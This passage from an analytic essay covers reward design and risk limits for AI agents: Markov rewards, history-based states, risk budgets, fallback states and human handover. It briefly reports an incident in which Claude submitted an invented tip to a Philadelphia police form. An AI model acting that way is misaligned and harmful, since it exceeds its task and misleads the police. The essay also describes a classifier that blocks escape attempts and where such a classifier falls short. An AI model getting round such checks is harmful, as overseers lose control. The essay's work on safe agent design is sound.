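Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward can express a rule for combining several scores, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can express it too. No weighted sum can express the risk limit, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the safety minimum. Safety doesn't affect the ranking above the minimum and usefulness doesn't affect it below, so both weights would have to be zero. In the route-finding example, a fixed penalty for risk failed because no weight selected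 the best plan. The theorem covers the ranking of all policies, so it applies even when some weight does select the best one.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if the developer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, some Markov reward will always achieve that, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But they argue that training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The best policy under a risk limit may also depend on how much risk the agent has already taken, rather than only on the current state.

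They also discuss tasks that depend on what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A rule like this would be useful for web agents, which often cannot withdraw a form after submitting it. Markov rewards typically cannot express such tasks either. A developer with a complete map could penalise entering states from which the agent cannot return, but the penalties might be wrong as soon as the map changed.

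### Putting the history into the state

One reply is to include in the state whatever matters about the past. If the state records how many shortcuts the agent has taken, a large penalty for the second shortcut solves the problem in Abel and colleagues' example. If it records the risk taken so far, the planner can enforce a risk limit. In principle, the state can include the agent's entire history, and the reward can then depend on anything the agent has done.

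Whole histories, such as the transcripts of language-model agents, almost never repeat, so the planner has no duplicates to merge. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on general histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

Each state also has less data as runs get longer. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded runs, and each step has two equally likely outcomes. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible histories, with an average of about one run each. After 20 steps there are over a million, and at least 99.9% of them have no runs. A single harmless run from a state shows, with 95% confidence, only that the risk there is below 95%.

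Storing a short summary adds far fewer states. A rounded running total of risk, like the one in the route-finding section, multiplies the number of states by only about a hundred. The summary could also record whether the agent has already met a restriction on the resource it is trying to reach, since other routes to that resource may also be off limits. But a summary works only if it includes the right facts. In the Philadelphia case, the state would have needed to include that the form went to the police and that its contents were invented.

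### Deadlines and risk budgets

A deadline restores the guarantee that the search ends. If the agent has a fixed number of steps and finitely many options at each, there are only finitely many plans, even if some steps have no cost. A deadline also makes consistent estimates admissible again, meaning they are lower bounds, because no steps remain at the deadline and the remaining risk there is zero. The state has to include the time left, because the same situation is riskier with 100 steps to go than with ten.

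The bound covers only harm that occurs before the deadline, so it would leave out the harm from a false tip that misleads an investigation a month later. The agent also cannot tell from a deadline whether it has completed the task. If the user can start another session, the risk keeps accumulating.

A risk budget carried across sessions restores an upper bound on the total risk. Each session receives a share, and the shares sum to no more than the overall limit. By Boole's inequality, the total risk is then within the limit even if the sessions' failures are related. With a limit of 10%, each of 100 sessions can have a risk of 0.1%. The bound requires that all copies of the agent draw on the same budget and that no session's risk is underestimated.

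For an endless series of sessions, the developer could allow a 5% risk in the first session, 2.5% in the second, and keep halving it. The total never exceeds 10%, but the tenth session gets less than 0.01%, which probably rules out most useful work. The developer could instead renew the budget regularly. With a budget of 1% a month and independent failures, the total risk can reach 11% after one year and 70% after ten. Renewing the budget limits how often harm occurs but not whether it ever does, which may be all a developer can realistically promise for a service meant to run indefinitely.

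### Fallback states and handing over to a person

A safe fallback state restores the option to stop. The planner can use it like the cautious policy in the first section, allowing an action only if the total risk, including the risk of retreating afterwards, is within the limit. If the planner doesn't underestimate these risks, this check restores the upper bound that approval requires. For a web agent, the fallback could be closing the page without submitting anything.

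This does not help with pruning, because if the agent can nearly always retreat safely, the lowest remaining risk is close to zero almost everywhere, and an admissible estimate can rule out very little. The fallback must also still exist after the action. Closing the police page would have been safe only until Claude submitted the form, because after that the tip would still have been in the system.

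Handing unlisted actions over to a person partly restores the assumption that the list of actions is complete. When the agent proposes one, nothing happens until someone decides, so the outcome is known. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that combines this handover with a fallback. A classifier checks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

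The handover happens only if the program detects that one is needed. A form submitted during a test with intended internet access does not clearly fit any of the classifier's categories. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built further tools since the incidents, and that in testing they blocked every case in its October report. This is encouraging, but success on known cases gives only limited evidence about actions nobody has yet thought of. Anthropic also acknowledges that alignment training alone is not sufficient, at least in the short term.

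People make mistakes too, so handing a decision over to a person limits the risk only if the developer knows how often people err. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful, a classifier refers 90% of these to a person, and the person wrongly approves 5% of those. Then 0.145% of all proposals still cause harm. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one harmful action in 1,000 proposals is 77%.
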